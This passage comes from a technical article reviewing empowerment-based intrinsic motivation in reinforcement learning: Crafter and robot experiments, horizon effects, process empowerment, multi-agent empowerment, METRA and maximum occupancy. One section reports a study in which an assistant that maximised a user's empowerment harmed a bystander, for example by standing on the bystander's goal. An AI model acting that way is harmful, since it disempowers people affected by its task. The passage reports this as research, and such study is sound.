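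Ji and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones that also seek empowered states. Agents using either earlier method barely moved in Ant, and in AntSoccer one of the two sometimes kicked the ball right into the corner, where the agent should have had less control over it. These comparisons need some caution because neither earlier method had complete public code, so the researchers had to write their own versions. They still show that agents with the same sensed variables and nominally the same goal can behave quite differently if they estimate empowerment differently.

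### Houses and zombies in Crafter

The most complex world in the paper is Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights off enemies. The agent sees only its surroundings, encoded as 1,345 numbers, and has 17 actions. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie, but the agent receives no reward for them.

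After a billion steps of training, the agent reached 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements in each episode. Ji and colleagues give about 5.5 as the best earlier result for an intrinsic reward with the same amount of training. Their count excludes nearly as many extra simulated steps, in which the method copies a state and tries skills from it to train its classifier. In one episode, the first policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword within 100 steps. From that point, different skills made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, built a furnace, slept or defeated an enemy.

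The agent also did some things that few people would have expected. Early in training, it built a "house" of plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. It also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. Another agent, rewarded with 1 for each step it stayed alive, learned to survive too but did not learn the more complex crafting, so the empowerment agent was doing more than avoiding death.

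How often the agent built houses for protection is much less certain than its achievement score. The achievement figures are averages over five training runs, each tested in 128 new worlds. The main pictures of house-building and survival come from one run per example, and the paper adds pictures of building from the other four runs, each from an episode that the researchers selected. The agent therefore put up structures of some kind in all five runs, but there is no count of how many episodes contained a house or how often the house kept enemies out. The agent may also have built some structures because building changed its inventory, whether or not they gave it shelter. The sensed variables in Crafter were the contents of the inventory, and placing a plant or a table uses up material, so a skill that uses up wood and saplings is easy to tell apart from one that keeps them.

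Even the achievement score doesn't follow empowerment closely. With one term of the skill reward removed throughout training, the agent reached more than 9 achievements, but its empowerment estimates were no longer valid. A variant with a different kind of classifier also did well on achievements while its empowerment estimates collapsed. A designer who saw only those estimates would have misjudged what that agent was doing.

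### How far ahead the agent looks

On the open grid, lengthening the horizon first sharpened the agent's preferences and then flattened them. In a world with rooms, it can also change which state the agent prefers. An example is a world of two 3 by 3 rooms, side by side, with a single door cell halfway along the wall between them. The agent has the same five actions as before and senses its position, so its empowerment is again the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach.

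| Horizon | Cells within reach from the centre of a room | Cells within reach from the door | Most empowered position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | Centre of a room, or the cell next to the door |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | Centre of a room |
| 3 | 11 | 15 | The door |
| 4 | 14 | 19 | The door |

An empowerment-driven agent can behave differently when only its horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead, changes. In a world of two rooms joined by a door, an agent at the door can only go left, go right or stay in one step, but in three steps it can get well into either room. An agent that starts in the middle of a room stays there at horizon 2 and walks to the door at horizon 3.

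Ji and colleagues found the same kind of shift in grids of 8 by 8 cells with internal walls. They look ahead a random number of steps, with probability $\gamma^k$ of looking at least $k$ steps ahead. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.5, they look four or more steps ahead only 6% of the time, and the most empowered states were at the central door in one grid and in the middle of each half in another. With a discount factor of 0.95, they look that far ahead 81% of the time, and empowerment peaked at the door. They explain this by the value of committing to a direction. Choosing "left" or "right" at a door makes a large difference to how soon the agent reaches any given place, and a smaller difference in the middle of a room.

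The goal of keeping options open does not determine which discount factor is right. If a designer chooses one to make training stable, that choice could lead the agent to stand in a doorway when the designer expected it to wait in the middle of the room.

The agent may also effectively use a shorter horizon than the one the designer sets. The block worlds allow about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 actions, and the agent tried 1,000. It will almost certainly find a position that one sequence in 100 leads to, but it has less than a 10% chance of finding one that only one sequence in 10,000 leads to. Positions at the edge of its reach tend to be this hard to find, so it misses many of them and reacts mostly to what is near. This is probably part of why the agents with lava spreading towards them carried on as normal for about the first ten turns.

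### Small actions with large effects

Empowerment also draws agents towards places where a small action makes a large difference later. Tiomkin and colleagues show this for machines with weak motors, by assuming that actions and noise are both small and treating their effects as proportional to their size. For one action and one sensed variable, the standard formula for channel capacity then gives

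$$\mathcal{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{k^2 P}{N}\right).$$

Here $P$ is the variance of the action, limited by the motor's strength, and $N$ is the variance of the sensor noise. The sensitivity $k$ is how far the later state moves per unit of action. With $P$ and $N$ fixed, the agent can raise its empowerment only by moving to a state where $k$ is larger. With several actions and variables, the full calculation adds up terms of this kind and divides the motor's power among them to maximise the total.

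Empowerment is connected to *Lyapunov exponents*, which measure how fast two nearly identical trajectories move apart. If the exponent is $\lambda$, a small gap grows roughly in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$ over time $t$. Tiomkin and colleagues define a controlled version, which counts only the gaps that the agent's actions can create.

A pendulum shows where the sensitivity comes from. Gravity works against a push when the pendulum hangs down, but adds to it when the pendulum stands upright. In half a second, a small push moves a one-metre pendulum 2.3 times as far if it starts upright as it does if it starts hanging down. In the simulations of Tiomkin and colleagues, an agent that looked half a second ahead swung a pendulum back and forth at full power for about 13 seconds, got it upright, and then kept it there with very small forces. The same rule balanced a pole on a moving cart. It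 also brought a double pendulum, whose motion can be chaotic, to rest with both links pointing up, although its only motor was at the joint between them.

Without correction, a one-degree error in the angle of the upright pendulum grows to about 11 degrees within a second, and a slight touch decides which way it falls. But the agent does correct it, and all these machines ended up in exactly the position the theory predicts. High sensitivity therefore doesn't make an agent unpredictable by itself, but it does mean that once the agent does something other than balance, a forecaster has to know its next small action very precisely.

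In the block world with spreading lava, an agent's early actions were close to arbitrary, but they affected how it survived later. Early on, the estimated number of reachable positions was between 55 and 65 for every available action, a difference of at most a quarter of a bit. The random choice of sequences used for the estimates could easily change the ranking of the actions, so chance largely decided which blocks the agent moved. An agent that happened to have put some blocks in the right places could later add a few more and stop the lava with a dam, while others had to survive some other way. By then, the scores of good and bad actions were so far apart that sampling errors had little influence.

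### Choosing the variables

If the sensed variables steer the agent, a designer might be able to make much of its behaviour predictable by choosing them well. The robot experiments support this up to a point. On average over five training runs, each agent went to the object it sensed, whether that was the ball or the cubes.

Someone had to choose which 2 of the 42 numbers describing the robot's world mattered, and that choice brings in knowledge of the task. It brings in much less than an external reward would, because it identifies the ball but not where the ball should go. The choice is easy to make in a simulator, where the ball's position is already a labelled number. A robot with a camera would first need something that finds the ball in the image.

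In Crafter, the choice may have contributed more. Ji and colleagues computed empowerment over the 12 numbers that describe the inventory, and many of the game's achievements, such as collecting stone or making a pickaxe, change the inventory. The researchers do not appear to report a run with the full observation, so it is unclear how much of the lead over earlier methods comes from directing the agent toward achievements that raise the score.

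Choosing which variables an agent senses also makes its behaviour only partly predictable. An agent that sensed only its inventory fought zombies and built houses, though neither is part of the inventory. An agent that sensed only its own position left behind staircases, tunnels and bridges. The designer could have predicted what each agent would try to control, but not what it would do to the rest of the world in the process.

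Behaviour also depends on details of training, such as the form of the classifier. In Ant, a version of the classifier that follows the definition of empowerment more strictly learned to tell skills apart by tiny movements, and the robot hardly went anywhere. In Crafter, this stricter version worked better than the standard one. A third, more flexible classifier gave higher estimates of empowerment in Ant than the standard one but led to worse behaviour. Knowing the sensed variables and the horizon is therefore not enough to predict whether the Ant robot will cross the arena or barely move.

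The reply assumes a lot of foresight, as the reason for restricting empowerment to the inventory in Crafter shows. The researchers left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent with full control over its health would need to be able to lower it as well as raise it, and so might have learned to hurt itself. They foresaw this because they knew the game and what its health bar is for. In a less familiar world, a designer would have to identify the troublesome variables before seeing what the agent does with them.

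## Noise and other agents

The 2005 open-loop definition covers only action sequences fixed in advance. In a noisy world, it can give a very low score to a state where an agent that reacts to events has plenty of control. Other agents cause a similar problem, because moves the agent can't predict act as noise.

### A coin that hides control

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, the agent presses one of two buttons, and a lamp then lights up or stays dark. Write the coin as $C$, the button as $A$ and the lamp as $S$, each with the value 0 or 1. The lamp is on if the button and the coin differ, and off if they match. This rule is called *exclusive-or*:

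$$S = A \oplus C.$$

If the agent chooses a button before the toss, the lamp comes on half of the time whichever button it chose. The entropy of the lamp is 1 bit whether or not the button is known, so the mutual information is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits. This is true for every way of choosing the button, so the capacity is also zero.

If the agent sees the coin first, it can turn the lamp on by pressing the button that differs from the coin, or keep the lamp off by pressing the one that matches. It can reliably choose either outcome, so it has 1 bit of control.

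The open-loop score is correct once the coin has landed, because the coin is then part of the agent's state and each button's result is certain. But an agent deciding whether to walk over to the lamp has to score it before the toss, when the open-loop definition assigns the lamp no value even though the agent would control it completely.

To fix the score for a reactive agent, the calculation has to include what the agent saw before it acted, as well as what it did. If the agent wants the lamp on half of the time, its button presses are as random as the coin, and the presses alone give no information about whether the lamp is on.

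*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a grid world where the same error would keep an agent out of most of the grid. A safe, narrow corridor leads to an open square whose cells alternate in colour like a chessboard's. On one colour only "left" and "right" are safe, and on the other only "up" and "down". A wrong action sends the agent to a trap that it rarely escapes, and a safe action sometimes fails to move it. An agent that checks its position can always choose a safe action, but one that follows a fixed sequence loses track of the colour it is on and soon falls into the trap.

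Gregor and colleagues calculated the exact open-loop empowerment for sequences of one to six actions. It was low inside the square and fell as the sequences got longer, so an agent that maximised it would stay in the corridor. They also trained an agent with skills that react to its position, and it learned to reach different parts of the square.

### Process empowerment

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, replace the fixed sequences with policies that react to what the agent senses along the way. For an agent that starts in state $s_0$ and takes $T+1$ actions, they define *process empowerment* as

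$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{proc}}(s_0) = \max_{\pi_0,\dots,\pi_T} I(S_{T+1};\, A_0,\dots,A_T,\, S_1,\dots,S_T \mid s_0).$$

The policy $\pi_t$ gives the probability of each action at step $t$, and it can depend on all earlier actions and observations. The mutual information measures how much the whole history of actions and observations reveals about the final state. As before, the agent uses the policies only to score states and chooses its actions by the greedy rule. In a deterministic world, process empowerment equals the open-loop value.

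The usual way to compute open-loop empowerment is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with arbitrary probabilities for the action sequences and repeatedly gives more weight to sequences that are easy to infer from the outcome. Tiomkin and colleagues extend it to policies, starting with a random policy for each step. Their program calculates how likely each history is given each final state, then updates the policies to favour actions that leave the agent with more control later and make the final state easier to predict from the history so far. It repeats both steps until the policies stop changing.

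They tested the measure in three small worlds:

- **Windy Bridge.** A three-step bridge over water connects a narrow strip of land to a wide open area. The agent dies if it enters the water, and wind sometimes moves it to a random neighbouring cell. Open-loop empowerment drops towards the middle of the bridge, so a greedy agent stays on the narrow side. Process empowerment rises steadily across the bridge and leads the agent over.
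- **Hallway.** A simple controller pushes the agent to the right, regardless of a horseshoe-shaped obstacle in the way. On some steps, the agent follows empowerment instead. Without noise, both measures steer it around the obstacle. With a 20% chance of a random move at each step, only process empowerment still does.
- **Race.** A controller drives the agent around a track but pushes it off at certain points. With 25% noise, process empowerment still keeps the agent on the track from many positions, while open-loop empowerment almost always fails.

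The bridge shows why reacting matters. Suppose a fixed sequence of actions takes the agent across and then left into the open area. If the wind holds the agent back by one cell, the same left turn takes it into the water. A reactive agent notices that it is still on the bridge and steps forward again.

Averaged over the whole bridge world, open-loop and process empowerment are equal when there is no wind. Both fall as the wind gets stronger, but open-loop empowerment falls faster. With a 30% chance of a random move, average process empowerment is 2.49 nats, equivalent to about 12 distinct outcomes. Tiomkin and colleagues designed these worlds to bring out the difference between the measures, and they present the results as maps and paths rather than success rates. The tests therefore show that the open-loop error can change what an agent does, but not how often it would matter in worlds that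 weren't designed to reveal it.

### What process empowerment counts

Process empowerment has its own flaw, which Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge. Its formula includes the agent's observations, so it counts the influence of random events that the agent only watches. Suppose the agent sees a coin land and the coin then stays as it fell. The agent has no control over the coin, but the first observation predicts the final state perfectly, so process empowerment is 1 bit. Some of the gap between the two measures in the windy worlds may therefore come from noise the agent observed rather than from control.

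Tiomkin and colleagues suggest a stricter version that measures only the information the actions carry about the outcome, while still letting the agent react. They do not yet have a comparable algorithm for it. This version would also undervalue the lamp. The lamp's value equals the button's exactly half of the time whatever the agent does, so the button alone can never fully determine the lamp.

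Two other approaches handle both coins correctly. One is to use skills, as Gregor and colleagues did. An agent with the skills "lamp on" and "lamp off" has 1 bit of control over the lamp, because the result reveals which skill it followed, but no pair of skills can affect a coin that has already landed. The other is *directed information*, which Philippe Capdepuy proposed for closed-loop empowerment, as Salge and colleagues describe. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* uses a version that covers every state along the way:

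$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\, S_t \mid S_0,\dots,S_{t-1}).$$

Each term counts only what the actions add beyond the predictions already available from earlier states. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) also treats directed information as the right starting point for a general definition. The table compares the measures, each calculated from before the toss.

| World | Open-loop | Process empowerment | Skills | Directed information |
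|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the coin, then sets the lamp | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Agent only watches the coin | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A practical drawback of skills is that learning methods usually estimate only a lower bound on the control available. Tiomkin and colleagues wanted an exact value, but their method works only in discrete worlds and needs a lot of computation. In the bridge world, three steps allow 64 action sequences, but up to 1,024 combinations of actions and intermediate positions. Updating the policies in parallel saves time but does not stop the growth in combinations.

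### Unpredictable neighbours

In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani tested how a second agent affects the first agent's empowerment. Both agents were discs on a flat surface. They accelerated constantly, could only steer, and bounced off each other. The second agent either turned at random, moved in a straight line that the first agent could predict, or stayed still.

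The researchers estimated the first agent's four-step empowerment from many starting positions. They simulated 625 steering sequences ten times each and measured how strongly the steering affected the agent's final position and speed. When a collision was possible but not certain, the random neighbour reduced empowerment substantially, because the same steering sequence led to different results each time. The predictable and fixed neighbours reduced it much less.

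A greedy agent therefore avoided the random neighbour, and only three of its plotted paths ended in a collision, whereas most did with the predictable neighbour. The agent did not avoid collisions as such. Where the discs already overlapped, empowerment could be higher than in open space, because the rebound gave the agent extra speed that it could partly steer.

This kind of avoidance is useful when an agent's task includes keeping away from others. Salge and colleagues imagine that an agent on a crowded shopping street could pass closer to people whose movements it predicts well. They also imagine a robot that follows a person to assist them. Empowerment could keep the robot out of dead ends and at a distance from the person while it waits.

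But the same incentive discourages the robot from approaching the person to hand over a tool, because the person is hard to predict and coming closer lowers the robot's score. A task reward would have to be large enough to outweigh this loss. A designer also can't rely on empowerment for safety, because the robot would have little reason to avoid someone who walks predictably in a straight line. Salge and colleagues suggest changing the agent's model of the world so that the agent expects a collision to break its motors. They accept that an ordinary collision-avoidance algorithm would be better if avoiding collisions were the explicit goal.

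How far the agent keeps away also depends on what it knows and how it plans. Contact with a neighbour could teach it to predict the neighbour better and so raise its empowerment later. Salge and colleagues speculate that an agent with a long enough horizon might accept a short-term loss for this reason, but they did not test it. They also scored states with fixed steering sequences. An agent that could respond to its neighbour's turns would probably lose less empowerment nearby and have less reason to stay away. (A neighbour that responds reliably can even add to empowerment, if only by answering meaningless messages.)

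### When every agent seeks empowerment

In the Hertfordshire study, only one agent sought empowerment. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, study groups in which every agent does. Each agent tries to control its own future state and treats the effects of the others' actions as noise. With one action and one sensed variable per agent, their formula for agent $i$ extends the earlier one for small actions:

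$$\mathcal{E}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{k_{ii}^2 P_i}{N_i + \sum_{j \neq i} k_{ij}^2 P_j}\right).$$

As before, $P$ is the variance of an agent's actions, $N$ is the variance of its sensor noise, and $k_{ij}$ is how strongly agent $j$'s action affects agent $i$'s future state. If the effect of an agent's actions on its own future state has 15 times the variance of its sensor noise, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment when alone. A neighbour with an equally large effect on that state reduces this to 0.48 bits.

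An agent with several actions must also decide how to divide its power among them, and the best division depends on what the other agents do. The program updates one agent at a time until none can gain by changing only its own division, a state called a *Nash equilibrium*. Each agent then takes the action that most increases its empowerment.

Shah and colleagues first simulated two pendulums joined at their tips by an elastic cord. Each agent sensed its own angle and could apply torque at its own hinge. When one motor was much stronger, that agent swung upright and stayed there while the cord held the weaker one back. When the motors were closer in strength, both agents could reach the top together, though each generally had less empowerment than an agent that dominated its partner. Below a torque of about 0.5 in the simulation's units, neither agent got upright.

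They then simulated a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading. Without empowerment, the flock soon moved in one direction, and each agent lost much of its control over its own heading. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams that moved in opposite directions. No agent had the goal of forming streams, and they would be hard to predict from the rule for a single agent.

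The outcome depends heavily on whose empowerment the agents maximise. When one pendulum acted to raise a second pendulum's empowerment, the second got upright even with motors too weak for it to do so when each maximised its own. When the rest of a flock of 100 agents maximised the empowerment of one chosen agent, they lined up with each other and the chosen agent moved in the opposite direction.

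The sensors and the way of counting options probably matter too. Shah and colleagues compare their flock with a 2019 study by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents also kept their options open, by maximising the number of different views they could reach, but stayed together and moved in the same direction. The studies differ in their sensors, actions and method of calculation, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

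Their method also relies on assumptions about the other agents that might not hold in a real group. It scores states with open-loop action sequences, which are fixed in advance, so agents don't respond to each other within the horizon. Each agent also chooses its next action as if the others would do nothing. Shah and colleagues suggest that a highly empowered group might be easier to steer towards an external goal, but they did not test the agents on a task.

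### Empowering one agent at another's expense

Some researchers build assistants that maximise a person's empowerment, so that they can help without knowing what the person wants. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can harm a bystander. The researchers placed a simulated user, an assistant and a bystander in random 5 by 5 grids with walls and movable boxes, and trained the assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on its abilities. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant left a bystander trapped in a corner because moving the box never helped the user. More capable assistants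 were not always more harmful. The rate was 56% when the assistant could push and pull the boxes next to it, but 27% when it could move any box and also freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues then rewarded an assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the original assistant had done harm and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals.

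## Control over things that do not matter

Empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent can choose between, and gives every outcome the same weight. If an agent senses only the device it operates, a two-position valve that controls a building's water supply gives it 1 bit of empowerment, while a 64-position switch that controls nothing gives it 6 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment may therefore spend its time on a useless object and gain no external reward.

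### A switch with 64 positions

Suppose the switch stands in one cell of a large open room laid out as a grid. An agent in that cell can turn it to any position with a single action, and it senses both the setting and its own location. Elsewhere it can only stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells. Its one-step empowerment is $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits at the switch and $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits in the open room. (From the switch it can also walk away, but that adds less than 0.1 bits.)

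For an agent that maximises the discounted sum of its empowerment with a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the switch is worth 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 bits, and staying in the open room is worth 23.2 bits. The agent loses nothing by walking to the switch, because each open cell on the way still yields 2.32 bits, so it will go there from any distance. It would even accept nine steps on a conveyor belt that took away all its control, since $60 \times 0.9^9$ is just over 23.2. A greedy agent that looks one step ahead is safer only because it can't detect the switch until it is one cell away.

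A longer horizon doesn't help. In five steps, an agent far from the switch can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. An agent at the switch can choose a setting and then walk up to four steps, or leave the setting alone and walk up to five. That gives 2,644 combinations of setting and location, or 11.4 bits.

The agent's behaviour at the switch depends on its reward. If it seeks potential empowerment, it only has to stand there. If it maximises effective empowerment, it turns the switch at random, like the robot with the notebook. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov compares the second case to people who get hooked on computer games, which are easy to control and respond at once. He thinks changing the agent's reward is unlikely to solve the problem, because every reward based on information has some version of it. The switch is a thought experiment that he did not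 test.

### Noise and controllable detail

Curious agents have a different version of the problem. An agent rewarded for wrong predictions can keep watching a source of noise forever. Suppose we replace the switch with a 64-sided die that rolls itself at every step. Even a perfect model of the die leaves 6 bits of uncertainty about the next roll, so the curious agent keeps earning reward. The die adds nothing to empowerment because no action affects it.

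The curious agent soon learns what each action does to the switch, and its reward falls to zero. The empowerment of the cell is still 6 bits on the thousandth visit, because it depends on what the agent can do there, not on what it has already learned. An empowerment-driven agent therefore keeps getting the same reward for returning to the cell.

Belikov describes a common way to protect curious agents from noise. A neural network learns to infer which action led from one state to the next, and the curiosity reward uses only the features that this network extracts. Those features need not include the die, since it doesn't help identify the action. They would include the setting of the switch, but the curiosity reward would still fade as the agent's predictions improved. This is one reason to combine rewards, as Belikov suggests, though a fading curiosity reward would have to be large to draw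 an agent away from a permanent reward of 6 bits.

### Messages without content

Another agent can take the place of the switch. Belikov imagines two agents, one of which picks a message at random while the other answers by a fixed rule, such as repeating it. Then they swap roles. The agent that starts can't predict the answer until it has chosen its message, after which it can predict it perfectly. With $K$ possible messages and a different answer to each, it has $\log_2 K$ bits of control over what it hears next, or 4.7 bits for a 26-letter alphabet.

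Both agents do best by choosing their opening messages uniformly at random, so they can earn a high reward without exchanging any useful information. This depends on replies taking little energy, because an agent gains no control by answering. Belikov notes that agents with limited energy might refuse to respond, which would lower their partner's empowerment.

### Continuous worlds and unlimited precision

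With continuous variables, an object doesn't even need many settings. The agent can gain empowerment by controlling a single quantity more precisely. If a sensor reading equals the agent's action plus independent Gaussian noise, the earlier formula for small actions applies with a sensitivity of 1. In bits, it is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{P}{N}\right),$$

where, as before, $P$ is the variance of the action and $N$ that of the noise. With $P = 1$ and $N = 0.01$, the capacity is 3.3 bits. If $N$ falls to 0.000001, it rises to 10 bits, although the agent can move the reading over practically the same range as before.

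For example, an agent might be able to vary its position in a hall by about 10 metres, with an error of about 1 metre. The ratio of the variances is 100, which gives 3.3 bits of empowerment. If the agent can also turn a small dial by about 1 centimetre, with an error of 0.01 millimetres, the ratio for the dial is a million, which gives 10 bits. Each halving of the error adds roughly one bit. With no error, the agent could in principle encode a message of any length in the exact position of the dial, so its empowerment would be infinite.

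This makes the original definition useless for comparing states in a noiseless continuous world, because wherever the agent has any continuous control the score is infinite. Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, get round this by assuming a small amount of Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation $\varepsilon$ in every state. For a single variable, the capacity is then approximately

$$C(s) \approx \max_{p(a)} h(S' \mid s) - \ln\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{2\pi e}\right).$$

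Here $h$ is differential entropy, the continuous counterpart of entropy. The last term is the same in every state, so dropping it doesn't change which state is best. The remaining term is largest when the agent spreads its outcomes evenly over everything it can reach, and it then equals the logarithm of the reachable volume. A drone in the open can reach a larger volume than one flying fast towards a wall, so it scores higher.

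This works well for a drone because it controls the same kind of quantity, its position, in every state. It helps less with the dial, because an agent away from the dial can't change the dial's angle. The reachable set is then flat in that direction and has no volume. If the designer puts the noise back, reaching the dial adds a finite number of bits, but that number depends on how small the designer assumed the noise to be.

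### Skills hidden in small movements

The size of an effect also makes no difference to empowerment in agents that learn skills. A robot with four skills that each take it 10 metres in a different direction has 2 bits of effective empowerment. So does a robot that twitches one leg by a millimetre in four different ways, provided the classifier can tell the twitches apart. Twitching is usually easier to learn, and once the classifier recognises every skill, larger movements bring no extra reward.

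Belikov describes an agent that starts at the centre of a circle and senses its position. It can divide the circle into slices, one for each skill, and stay so close to the centre that it hardly moves. Adding more skills may only make the slices thinner. The Ant robot that barely moved under the stricter classifier shows that this can happen in practice.

In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) trace the problem to mutual information, which depends on probabilities and not on distances, so multiplying every coordinate by a thousand leaves it unchanged. Park and colleagues replace it with a quantity that also depends on how far apart the outcomes of different skills are. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) lists two earlier methods that also use distance. One uses the straight-line distance between states, and the other uses a distance that takes controllability into account. Straight-line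 distance means little when the states are camera images, so Park and colleagues use the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another.

Their method, METRA, trains a network $\phi$ that assigns each state a point in a small abstract space. The skill label $z$ is a direction in that space, and at each step the agent earns a reward for moving in that direction. Over an episode of $T$ steps the rewards add up to

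$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\right)^\top z = \left(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)\right)^\top z.$$

Training also limits the distance between the points for consecutive states to 1. If $z$ has length 1, a skill can earn at most 2 if it ends two steps from its starting state, however long the robot twitches on the way, and up to 150 if it ends 150 steps away.

Park and colleagues tested METRA in five simulated environments where robots walk or handle objects. They report that METRA was the first method of its kind to learn varied ways of moving from camera images alone for both a four-legged robot and a humanoid.

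Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, dispute the explanation for this success. They point out that METRA's program applies the limit of 1 only to the average squared distance between consecutive points. Some steps can therefore be longer than 1, and the bound in terms of steps no longer holds exactly. They also show that METRA trains $\phi$ in almost the same way as a method that maximises a lower bound on mutual information. For a change $\Delta\phi$ between consecutive points, that bound is

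$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\phi^\top z\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\, e^{\Delta\phi^\top z'}\right],$$

where $z'$ is a randomly drawn label. The second expectation grows as the agent takes longer steps in the abstract space, so subtracting it discourages such steps. METRA leaves this term out of the agent's reward, which amounts to adding a bonus for exploration.

Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to build a simpler method, *contrastive successor features*, which trains $\phi$ directly on the lower bound but keeps the exploration bonus. It performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks, so explicit distances may be unnecessary. The plain mutual information objective is still not enough on its own, because the simpler method needs the bonus to learn skills that cover many states.

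Neither method measures whether a large change is useful. METRA would give little reward for changing the 64-position switch, because every setting is one step from every other. If the agent instead had to turn a wheel one click at a time between two stops, the first and last of 64 positions would be 63 steps apart. Turning the wheel from end to end could then earn as much reward as walking 63 steps across the room.

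### Empowerment and maximum occupancy

Some researchers argue more broadly that agents that seek empowered states do too few different things. They propose the *maximum occupancy principle*, under which an agent maximises the entropy of its future actions and, optionally, of the states that follow them. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) compares such agents with empowerment agents in two simulated worlds.

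One world had four rooms with a food source in a corner of each, and every step used energy. The empowerment agent looked five steps ahead and preferred the middle of a room, where it could reach the most places. It went to the food when its energy ran low, returned to the middle, and repeated this trip indefinitely. The occupancy agent eventually visited all four rooms, but still went almost straight to food when it was close to starving.

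The other world was a cart with a pole hinged on top, and an episode ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge. The empowerment agent kept the pole nearly upright with constant small corrections. The occupancy agent swung it from side to side over a much wider range of angles. The empowerment agent's behaviour varied little, and that variation came from errors in estimating its empowerment, so a better estimate made it even more predictable. *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023) likewise found that empowerment agents kept to a relatively small set of states and actions.

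In the later food experiment, the empowerment agent stayed near one of two sources. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote attributed this partly to its five-step horizon. The sources were eight moves apart, so the agent could not take the other one into account. They did not try a ten-step horizon because of the computation required. With five actions, there are 9.8 million possible ten-step sequences, compared with 3,125 five-step sequences.

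These comparisons are good evidence that greedy empowerment agents can fall into narrow routines, but weaker evidence that maximum occupancy is better, because the occupancy agent maximises varied behaviour. Moreno-Bote, who helped propose the maximum occupancy principle, is also an author of all three papers. The occupancy agents planned over an unlimited, discounted future, while the empowerment agents chose each move by a score that covered only the next three or five steps. A narrow routine may also be what a designer wants, as with a pole that has to stay upright.

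Maximum occupancy doesn't solve the problem of the switch either. If each setting has its own action, the agent can earn up to 6 bits of action entropy per step by turning the switch at random. It would earn the same amount if the switch were jammed, even though a jammed switch would add nothing to empowerment. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe a variant that measures randomness relative to a default policy, which removes the preference for places with many actions. They don't adopt it, because seeking such places is part of the principle.

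An occupancy agent can also be drawn to noise if its reward includes the entropy of the next state. In a version of the four-room world, agents in one room moved at random whatever action they chose. They spent more time there when next-state entropy had more weight in the reward, and less when they gave more weight to the future, since they couldn't reliably get food while in the room.

### Possible remedies

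Belikov mainly proposes the limited energy supply described earlier, which would force the agent to leave the object now and then to recharge. He suggests testing it in a predator–prey world with a controllable toy, a source of noise and a communication channel, but has not reported results. The occupancy experiments limited energy but contained no toy. Their empowerment agents either went off to eat and then returned to a favourite place, or settled near the food.

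An agent with a switch would probably do the same. If a full charge lasts 100 steps and the charger is ten steps from the switch, the agent can spend about 80 of every 100 steps at the switch. Scarce energy would stop this only if the agent didn't have enough energy to keep returning, for example because turning the switch used a lot of it.

Belikov also proposes competition, which he has not tested either. Other agents might disturb the toy, fight over it or change the world so that it stops working. But he says this could fail because predictable rivals would hardly reduce the agent's control, or because two agents might each keep their own toy and leave the other's alone.

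Adding noise to the sensors is better justified, because it makes empowerment finite in continuous worlds. Daubt and Redder multiplied their noise-based score by a reward for approaching a target and tested the result on a simulated drone. The drone reached the target in 89% to 99% of 100 test layouts, depending on a safety setting, compared with 82% without the score. The task included no useless object to control, so it didn't test whether noise stops an agent from fixating on one.

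In the switch example, if noise blurred each group of eight neighbouring settings into one, the switch would still have eight distinguishable outcomes, or 3 bits, which is more than the open room offers. The designer would have to blur the switch further while keeping the agent's sense of its own position precise, and to do that they would need to know in advance that the switch doesn't matter.

A designer who knows this can leave the setting out of the sensed variables. All 64 settings then count as the same outcome, so the switch has no value in itself. If one setting opens a door, the agent still gets credit for the extra cells it can reach within its horizon. Researchers have tried restricting the sensed variables with the pushable box and the ball-kicking robot.

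## The cost of exploring for empowerment

An agent with an accurate model of its world can find its most empowered states by computation alone, though this may take a lot of computation. In an unfamiliar world, it must also gather experience to learn what its actions do. A reward for empowerment doesn't reliably make it gather that experience, so designers often add a second reward for novelty or uncertainty.

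### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

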